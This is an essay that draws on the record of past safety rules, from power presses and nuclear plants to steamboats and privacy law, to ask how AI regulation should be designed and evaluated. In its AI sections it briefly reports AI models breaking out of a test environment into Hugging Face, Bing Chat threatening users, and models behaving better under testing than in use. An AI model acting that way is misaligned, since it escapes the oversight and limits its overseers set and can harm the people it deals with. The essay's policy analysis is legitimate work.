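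Rules that are stricter for new products can help dangerous old ones stay on the market, as the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did for existing chemicals. Yet vehicle standards, which apply almost entirely to new cars, have been among the most successful rules. The difference may be that old cars wear out within a couple of decades, while a company can keep making an old chemical indefinitely.

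### The power-press rule of 1988

A mechanical power press shapes metal by driving a heavy ram down onto a fixed bed. OSHA's 1971 rule, based on an industry standard, required the operator to start every stroke by hand or foot. The usual hand control is a pair of buttons too far apart to press with one hand, which keeps the operator's hands away from the ram. Using the buttons is tiring and slow, and they do not protect anyone else near the press.

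European factories used a curtain of light across the press opening to detect anything in the danger zone. The press started its stroke as soon as the curtain was clear and stopped if someone reached in. American firms could use a light curtain to stop a press but not to start one. In 1976 OSHA let one Ohio company, Interlake Stamping, try the European method. According to OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021), Interlake's presses became 30 percent more productive, and in 26 years no worker was injured while using the system.

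OSHA opened the method to everyone in 1988, provided that an OSHA-approved independent body certified each system at installation and every year after. Industry and unions had both recommended this, and Germany and Sweden had similar schemes run by the government. OSHA forecast net savings of $100 million to $129 million a year.

No organisation ever completed an application to become a certifier. When OSHA (2004) asked industry and union experts why, they said the certifier had to confirm that no single failure could injure anyone. A press has only one brake, one clutch and one transmission, so nobody could honestly confirm that. A worker who lost a hand might sue the certifier as well as the manufacturer. Testing laboratories were also used to checking a single product against a fixed standard, rather than a press together with its sensors, controls and installation.

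The Office of Technology Assessment thought OSHA could have anticipated the problem. OSHA had relied on evidence from about 1984 and hadn't updated it, although lawsuits over dangerous products were increasing and insurers were becoming more cautious. By 1995 no firm had installed the system under the new rule, and some were turning to faster light curtains that didn't need a certificate.

The 1988 rule failed to make the method usable, but it didn't make things worse, because the method was already illegal. The 1971 ban may have done more harm. Employers reported 384 amputations on these presses between 1995 and 2000, and the true number was probably higher. But the most common cause of press injuries was a bypassed safety system, and a light curtain can be bypassed too.

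Interlake's clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, reported 6 to 7 amputations per 1,000 press workers. If that is an annual rate, a firm with ten operators would expect fewer than two amputations in 26 years, so it could easily have none by chance.

OSHA's failure to fix the rule is harder to excuse. In a 2004 review, OSHA concluded that it should adopt something close to the industry's latest standard, which didn't require outside certification. It asked the public for comments in 2007 and 2021 but didn't change the rule. Interlake applied for a permanent exemption in 2011, found OSHA's conditions too expensive, and removed its system in 2013. OSHA knew of no other company still using one. In September 2025, OSHA was still seeking to extend its approval to collect the paperwork the rule requires.

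### Eight rules compared

The table shows how four rules or groups of rules that worked and four that didn't rate on each feature. The ratings are rough judgments, and a dash means the feature doesn't apply or the evidence is unclear.

| | Lead in petrol | Vehicle standards | Grain dust | Asbestos limits and bans | Furniture flame test | Norwegian car inspections | Power presses | 1976 chemicals law |
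| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Result** | Paid off | Paid off | Probably paid off | Less disease, but late | May have backfired | No measured benefit | No effect | Changed little |
| Large, measurable harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Short causal path | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proven remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
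| Flexible method | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | – |
| Time to adapt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement reached the worst cases | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Rarely | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Revised after early results | Yes | Yes | No | Slowly | After 38 years | – | No | After 40 years |
| Old and new treated alike | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

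Whether a rule had a proven remedy matches whether it paid off in seven of the eight cases, the best fit of any feature. The exception is the power-press rule, where the remedy worked but the conditions kept anyone from using it. Early revision also fits fairly well. Nearly every case involved a large harm and time to adapt, whether or not the rule paid off, so these features can't explain the differences. Flexibility and equal treatment show no clear pattern.

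Eight selected cases can't establish causes. If each of the eight features were present or absent at random, there would still be about a 25 percent chance that at least one matched the results in seven or more of the cases. These rules are also famous because of how they turned out, and it is easier to call a remedy proven after learning that it worked. Revision may partly result from success, since officials have more reason to improve a rule worth keeping. A proper test would randomly select far more rules and rate their features before looking at the results.

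### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the critics' strongest example outside these fields, because strict safety rules may have made a relatively safe source of energy too expensive to build. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers American reactors finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Their inflation-adjusted cost per unit of capacity nearly tripled between those begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Many plants finished after the accident cost far more still.

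Studies differ on how much of the increase in nuclear plant costs was due to safety rules. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blamed constantly tightening regulation for quadrupling the cost of a plant. New requirements added steel and concrete, and they caused redesigns and delays during which builders kept paying interest and wages. Cohen was a prominent supporter of nuclear power, and he attributed to regulation almost all of the increase that inflation didn't explain.

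In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed about 30 percent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to safety requirements. When they broke down the same increase by type of spending, they found that more than half came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. They also found that workers on recent projects were much less productive than the industry had expected.

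The 30 percent figure seems a better guide than Cohen's, but it may be too low. Some of the extra supervision was meant to satisfy regulators, and the study starts in 1976, after much of the increase had happened. Safety rules therefore probably caused a substantial part of the growth in costs, but poor management, unfinished designs and low productivity also contributed a great deal.

Experience elsewhere supports this. Lovering and colleagues found that reactor construction costs in South Korea fell by about half over several decades, while one utility repeatedly built similar designs. Korea had safety rules too, although a 2012 scandal over forged safety certificates suggests that companies didn't always follow them. In Georgia, the two Vogtle reactors that started up in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice the original forecast of about $14 billion, even though regulators had approved the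 design before the main construction began. The detailed engineering was incomplete, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

High reactor costs can lead to more deaths if utilities burn coal instead. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power caused far fewer than one. A large reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause roughly 170 deaths a year, or about 7,000 over 40 years. By comparison, a United Nations report in 2005 estimated that the Chernobyl disaster would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Coal plants with modern pollution controls do much less harm, and a utility that cancels a reactor may build a gas plant or nothing.

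American utilities cancelled about 100 reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. If safety rules caused a fifth of those cancellations and coal replaced the lost power, the rules would have led to about 3,400 deaths a year. To offset those deaths, they would have needed to prevent an accident as deadly as Chernobyl roughly every 14 months. But growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973 and interest rates were high, so utilities would have cancelled many of these plants anyway. Some safety spending was also clearly valuable. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material from a partly melted reactor, while the Chernobyl reactor had no comparable structure. Nuclear regulation may well have backfired overall, but nobody has separated the effect of the rules from the other reasons utilities stopped building.

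## What carries over to AI regulation

Critics of AI regulation often cite drug approval and nuclear power, while supporters cite clean air and leaded petrol. AI has something in common with each of these cases, but unlike them, its products change within months and the worst harm people fear from it has never happened. The record of older rules can help us design AI rules, but we can't use it to predict whether those rules will make people safer overall.

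### The claim that AI rules will backfire

Tabarrok argued in 2024 that government involvement would probably worsen the main dangers of AI, which are people misusing it and AI systems acting against human interests. In his view, governments neglect harm that falls abroad or after the next election, want AI for their own armed forces, and protect well-organised groups such as copyright holders. He expects governments to repeat what they did with nuclear technology, when they raced to build weapons while restricting civilian nuclear power.

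Tabarrok adds that campaigners can't count on a good law staying good. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. He says the law now obstructs solar and wind farms while exempting oil and gas.

The 2026 essay from Out of Control criticises a narrower idea. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said the administration might hold back advanced models until they had been "proven safe", like drugs. The essay replies that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". It also argues that paperwork favours large companies over start-ups, and that requiring approval for tools that produce speech may be unconstitutional. It would accept voluntary testing, technical standards and quick responses to specific threats.

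Comparing years with months exaggerates the delay, because the figure for drugs covers all of development. The FDA's deadlines for reviewing an application are now six to ten months. If a model is useful for a year, a ten-month review would use up most of its life, but a 30-day test would use up only 8 percent. Customers would still have the previous model in the meantime, so they would lose only the improvement. The objection is therefore much stronger against a review as long as the FDA's than against a month of testing.

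Another common argument against AI regulation is that it would let China overtake the United States. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But a gap that closes this quickly also weakens the case for a rule in only one country, since a dangerous ability restricted there may soon be available elsewhere.

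### Which older rules are the right comparison?

The commenter tlevin objected that Tabarrok had conflated the claim that governments will regulate AI badly by default with the claim that campaigning for particular AI rules does harm. To support the second claim with examples like NEPA, Tabarrok would have to explain why they are a better guide to AI than the Clean Air Act or the ban on leaded petrol. Tabarrok answered that governments can use even a well-aimed law for other purposes, and that stoking fear of AI helps bad proposals as well as good ones. This warning is sensible, but it doesn't establish how often AI rules would backfire.

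Nuclear power is a fair comparison in one respect, because its regulators were also trying to prevent rare disasters. But changes to requirements should do less damage in AI, because a company can usually modify a model far more cheaply than a utility can rebuild a half-finished reactor.

Other commenters questioned Tabarrok's account of incentives. David Mathers pointed out that a government can restrict AI companies and still spend heavily on military AI, so military spending is not a reason to avoid the restrictions. Rules that slow commercial research may even slow the military projects that depend on it. In replies to Tabarrok's essay on another site, a reader asked why anyone should trust companies that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell their assets for. A retiring farmer, for example,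 won't exhaust the soil just before selling the farm.

The farmer has a financial reason to protect the soil because buyers pay less for exhausted land. Harm to strangers lowers the sale price only if courts will make the new owner pay for it. Even then, a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, as the asbestos bankruptcies showed.

### Harm, remedies and room for error

People can already count some harms from AI. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Regulators could track such break-ins much as they track factory explosions, but they have no similar record for an AI-assisted epidemic or for AI systems that escape human control.

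Having a proven remedy was the feature most closely associated with success among the eight older rules compared earlier. AI has some proven remedies, mostly ordinary security measures such as cutting test systems off from the internet. There is much less evidence that testing a model before release reduces the harm it causes afterwards.

Harm from AI may also appear at very different speeds. A company hacked by an AI agent may notice within days, so officials could soon see whether a security rule was working. If chatbots harmed children's development, the damage might take years to show, as it did with asbestos. A sudden catastrophe might leave no chance to correct a rule that had failed.

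Mistakes are easiest to reverse when a company runs a model on its own computers. The company can withdraw a dangerous model quickly, and a regulator that wrongly delayed a safe one can allow its release. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, which they can run and modify themselves, nobody can recall every copy. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the American framework for testing models before release exempts open-weight models made by American companies. The exemption may be reasonable while those models are less capable, but it leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo.

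### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, set out the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs and ask whether advanced AI meets them. (Daniel Carpenter also led the work on FDA deadlines described earlier.)

A drug is a fixed molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients is all about the same product. But a customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. The regulator must decide when a modified model needs a new approval, and whether evidence about one version still applies to another.

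Drug regulators also know where to look for most problems. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar side effect with established tests. People testing an AI model have to imagine what might go wrong, and they can miss the scenario that matters. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in real use.

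Compliance is also harder to observe in AI than in drug development. A drug trial involves hospitals, outside scientists and funding agencies, whereas an AI company can run its tests in private. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their follow-up studies after a drug is approved. Companies promised 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

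Carpenter and Ezell also note that a drug that fails its trials can sit harmlessly on a shelf, while a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that a model under test can also do damage by itself. Approval at release would come too late to prevent either, so a regulator might also need rules for training and testing.

Some conditions are more favourable. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that data centres could probably detect it, and the cost limits the number of companies to watch. Drug companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA because they will need its approval again, and the same would apply to AI companies that release new models every few months. Carpenter and Ezell therefore don't rule out approval for AI. They think better tests and experience with lighter rules could make it more practical.

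In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Ion Stoica (2026) argues that regulation should focus on what AI systems do after release, with tests before release as a minimum. The case of the painkiller Vioxx supports monitoring products after release, but monitoring helps less if the first serious failure is a disaster. Stoica co-founded several AI companies that such rules might affect.

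### Steamboats, meat and red flags

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey (2026) compares the bill with early rules for other new technologies and finds that first attempts at regulation often failed.

Congress began regulating steamboat safety in 1838, after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded and killed about 150 people. It told local judges to appoint inspectors, but it didn't define a safe boiler or specify how many lifeboats a boat needed. At least 70 people died in 1852 on the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Congress passed detailed standards 33 days later but still left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and running on a patched boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created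 a national inspection service in 1871.

Lindsey concludes that AI needs specific standards, central enforcement and rules on use as well as design. The steamboat story supports this, but it consists of a few famous disasters and includes no death rates. The 1838 and 1852 laws might have made each journey safer even though serious accidents continued.

The food and drug law of 1906 required accurate lists of ingredients, but it didn't require companies to show that a product was safe before selling it. Lindsey sees a similar weakness in SB 1047, which would have covered models based on what went into them rather than what they could do. To be covered, a model had to cost more than $100 million to train and use more than 10²⁶ calculations. One forecast put the cost of that much training at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. The bill would then have missed models it was written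 to cover. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used about 3 percent of the bill's computing threshold, yet on one test it outscored leading models from a few months before.

A rule can also outlast the technology it was meant for. In 1865 Britain limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and made someone walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, but the limits also applied to the much lighter cars of the 1880s and 1890s. Parliament didn't raise the speed limit until 1896.

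Critics say the law lost Britain its early lead in cars, though Lindsey doesn't try to prove it. The first petrol cars appeared in the mid-1880s, so for them the delay was closer to ten years than thirty. Nobody seems to have measured how many accidents the law prevented, but a fixed review date could have avoided much of the delay.

### How much evidence to demand first

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI rules should rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that requiring too much evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from being produced. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Many AI researchers also depend on the industry for jobs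 or funding. Tobacco companies once used calls for more research to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules include requirements to register models, report incidents and assess risks. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule because the process produces evidence. They list 15 process measures and report that, as of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

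Casper and colleagues' historical examples favour early action partly because they picked cases in which the warnings proved right. They also call the risk of registering too many models "practically negligible", which is plausible for a short form but not for every process rule. NEPA, Tabarrok's example of a law gone wrong, is a process rule. It requires a study rather than a particular result, and it became expensive largely because opponents can sue over flaws in the study. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare AI companies' safety documents, which could encourage careful work but might also invite similar lawsuits.

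Incident reporting is a better candidate than most safety rules for carrying over to AI. LawAI, a legal research group, considers voluntary reporting insufficient and wants companies to be required to report incidents to a government that can investigate serious ones. Mandatory reports would give researchers something like the crash records that made vehicle rules easy to study. Recorded incidents would probably jump at first, as recorded injuries can when injury logs improve.

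### Why the record says little about catastrophes

Researchers can evaluate car and workplace rules because accidents are common. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even with a 28 percent chance of disaster on every flight, there would be a 5 percent chance of nine successes in a row (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

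The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose companies have released 300 powerful models without a catastrophe. If each release carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of that record (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that risk and 100 releases a year, a catastrophe within a year would be more likely than not.

This uncertainty weakens confident claims for and against regulation. Suppose a rule causes 1,000 deaths a year by delaying useful AI, and a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. The rule saves lives on average if it reduces the annual chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000 (1,000 ÷ 10,000,000). It might easily do that, but it might also raise the chance by the same amount, for instance by pushing research into secret military projects.

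No study of cars, drugs or factories can tell us which is more likely, and decades without a catastrophe wouldn't settle it either.

An exchange in the replies to Tabarrok shows how much depends on guesses about these probabilities. Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7 percent of people die each year, and used this as the cost of pausing advanced AI for a year. On that view, a pause would have to improve humanity's chance of survival by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. (This assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every one of those deaths, so the real threshold is probably lower.)

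Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, thought that a well-timed pause would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the total risk at not much above 10 percent and doubted that a pause could remove most of it. Both gave personal judgments, and the history of safety rules can't show who is right.

### Rules that researchers could study now

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model taken off the market (高). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

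The office also takes complaints from the public and whistleblowers. But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

A simple comparison of Europe with the United States could miss much of the Act's effect. Companies often sell the same model in both places, so an improvement made for European regulators would protect Americans too. Researchers might learn more from features that companies release in one market before the other.

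The American system is harder to study. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release. Ramkumar says the resulting framework covers only closed American models with leading hacking abilities. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the government had not published the framework by October. Without the text, outsiders can't reliably tell which models it covers, so they can't divide models into a regulated group and a comparison group.

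The framework is officially voluntary, and Just Security notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing. In practice, companies seem to have little choice. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, and that OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

The government had already gone further with Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 it forced the company to withdraw its two most powerful models, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing and suggests it had more to do with a feud over military use than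 with safety.

The 19 days are long enough to measure some costs. Researchers could compare the output of software teams that relied on the withdrawn models with that of teams using a rival's. Any safety benefit would be much harder to detect. If criminals had been using these models for ten serious break-ins a month, the withdrawal would have prevented about six at most, and fewer if some criminals switched to another model.

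### Evidence from privacy law

The closest digital rule with a longer record is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. They calculated that it would reduce the value of apps to users by about a third in the long run, without counting any gain in privacy. The study mainly compares the market before and after the law, so other changes in the store could explain part of the fall.

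Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology, such as advertising tools, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, which made the market 17 percent more concentrated. This supports the argument that complex rules favour large companies, but by the end of 2018 the effect remained only in advertising.

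These studies show that a digital rule can be costly, but not that it backfired, because they didn't measure whether people's data became safer.

Most estimates of the cost of AI rules are forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission expected the AI Act's requirements to add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, forecast a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers whose cost study the think tank had used objected that it applied their highest figures far too widely. Nobody can yet check either forecast against actual spending, because the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

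### A plan for evaluating one AI rule

A government test before release would be a good rule to evaluate first, because it is already in use and close to what critics fear. A small agency can't test every model thoroughly, but it could test all of the most capable ones and choose randomly from the next tier, as OSHA did with dangerous workplaces.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Rule | Government experts test a model for 30 days before release, and the company fixes any severe flaws they find |
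| Outcome | Severe flaws that independent testers find in 200 hours of work during the month after release |
| Baseline data | The same independent test on 40 models released in the year before the rule, with an average of 10 flaws and a standard deviation of 4 |
| Comparison group | 80 next-tier models over two years, of which 40 chosen by lot get the government test and 40 get only the company's own tests |
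| Review date | Releases from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2029, with results published by 31 December 2029 |
| Result that counts as failure | The study rules out a reduction of 2 or more flaws per model |

The agency would have to define a severe flaw in advance. Such a flaw might be a repeatable way to make the model break into a copy of a company's network, or to get past the model's safeguards and obtain working attack software. The independent testers shouldn't know which models the government has tested.

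The agency should draw the lots before companies begin their final tests. If a company then does less testing because the government will do it instead, the results will reflect this. The study should also record what the delay and the repairs cost. Protection against catastrophes can't be measured directly, so the study has to rely on the assumption that a model with fewer ordinary flaws is also less likely to cause a catastrophe.

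With 40 models in each group, the margin of error would be about 1.8 flaws either way. Finding the same number of flaws in both groups would therefore rule out a reduction of 2 flaws, or 20 percent. The rule would then have failed and should lapse unless lawmakers renew it.

Whether a government testing rule backfires has to be calculated separately, because customers keep using an older model while the test delays its replacement. Suppose the older model has 12 flaws, the replacement has 10 before the test, and the test delays the replacement by one month. Without the rule, customers would use the replacement for 12 months, which gives a total of 120 when flaws are multiplied by months of use. If the test removes three flaws, customers spend one month with 12 flaws and 11 months with 7, for a total of 89. If it removes none, the total is 122, and the rule has left customers slightly less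 safe.
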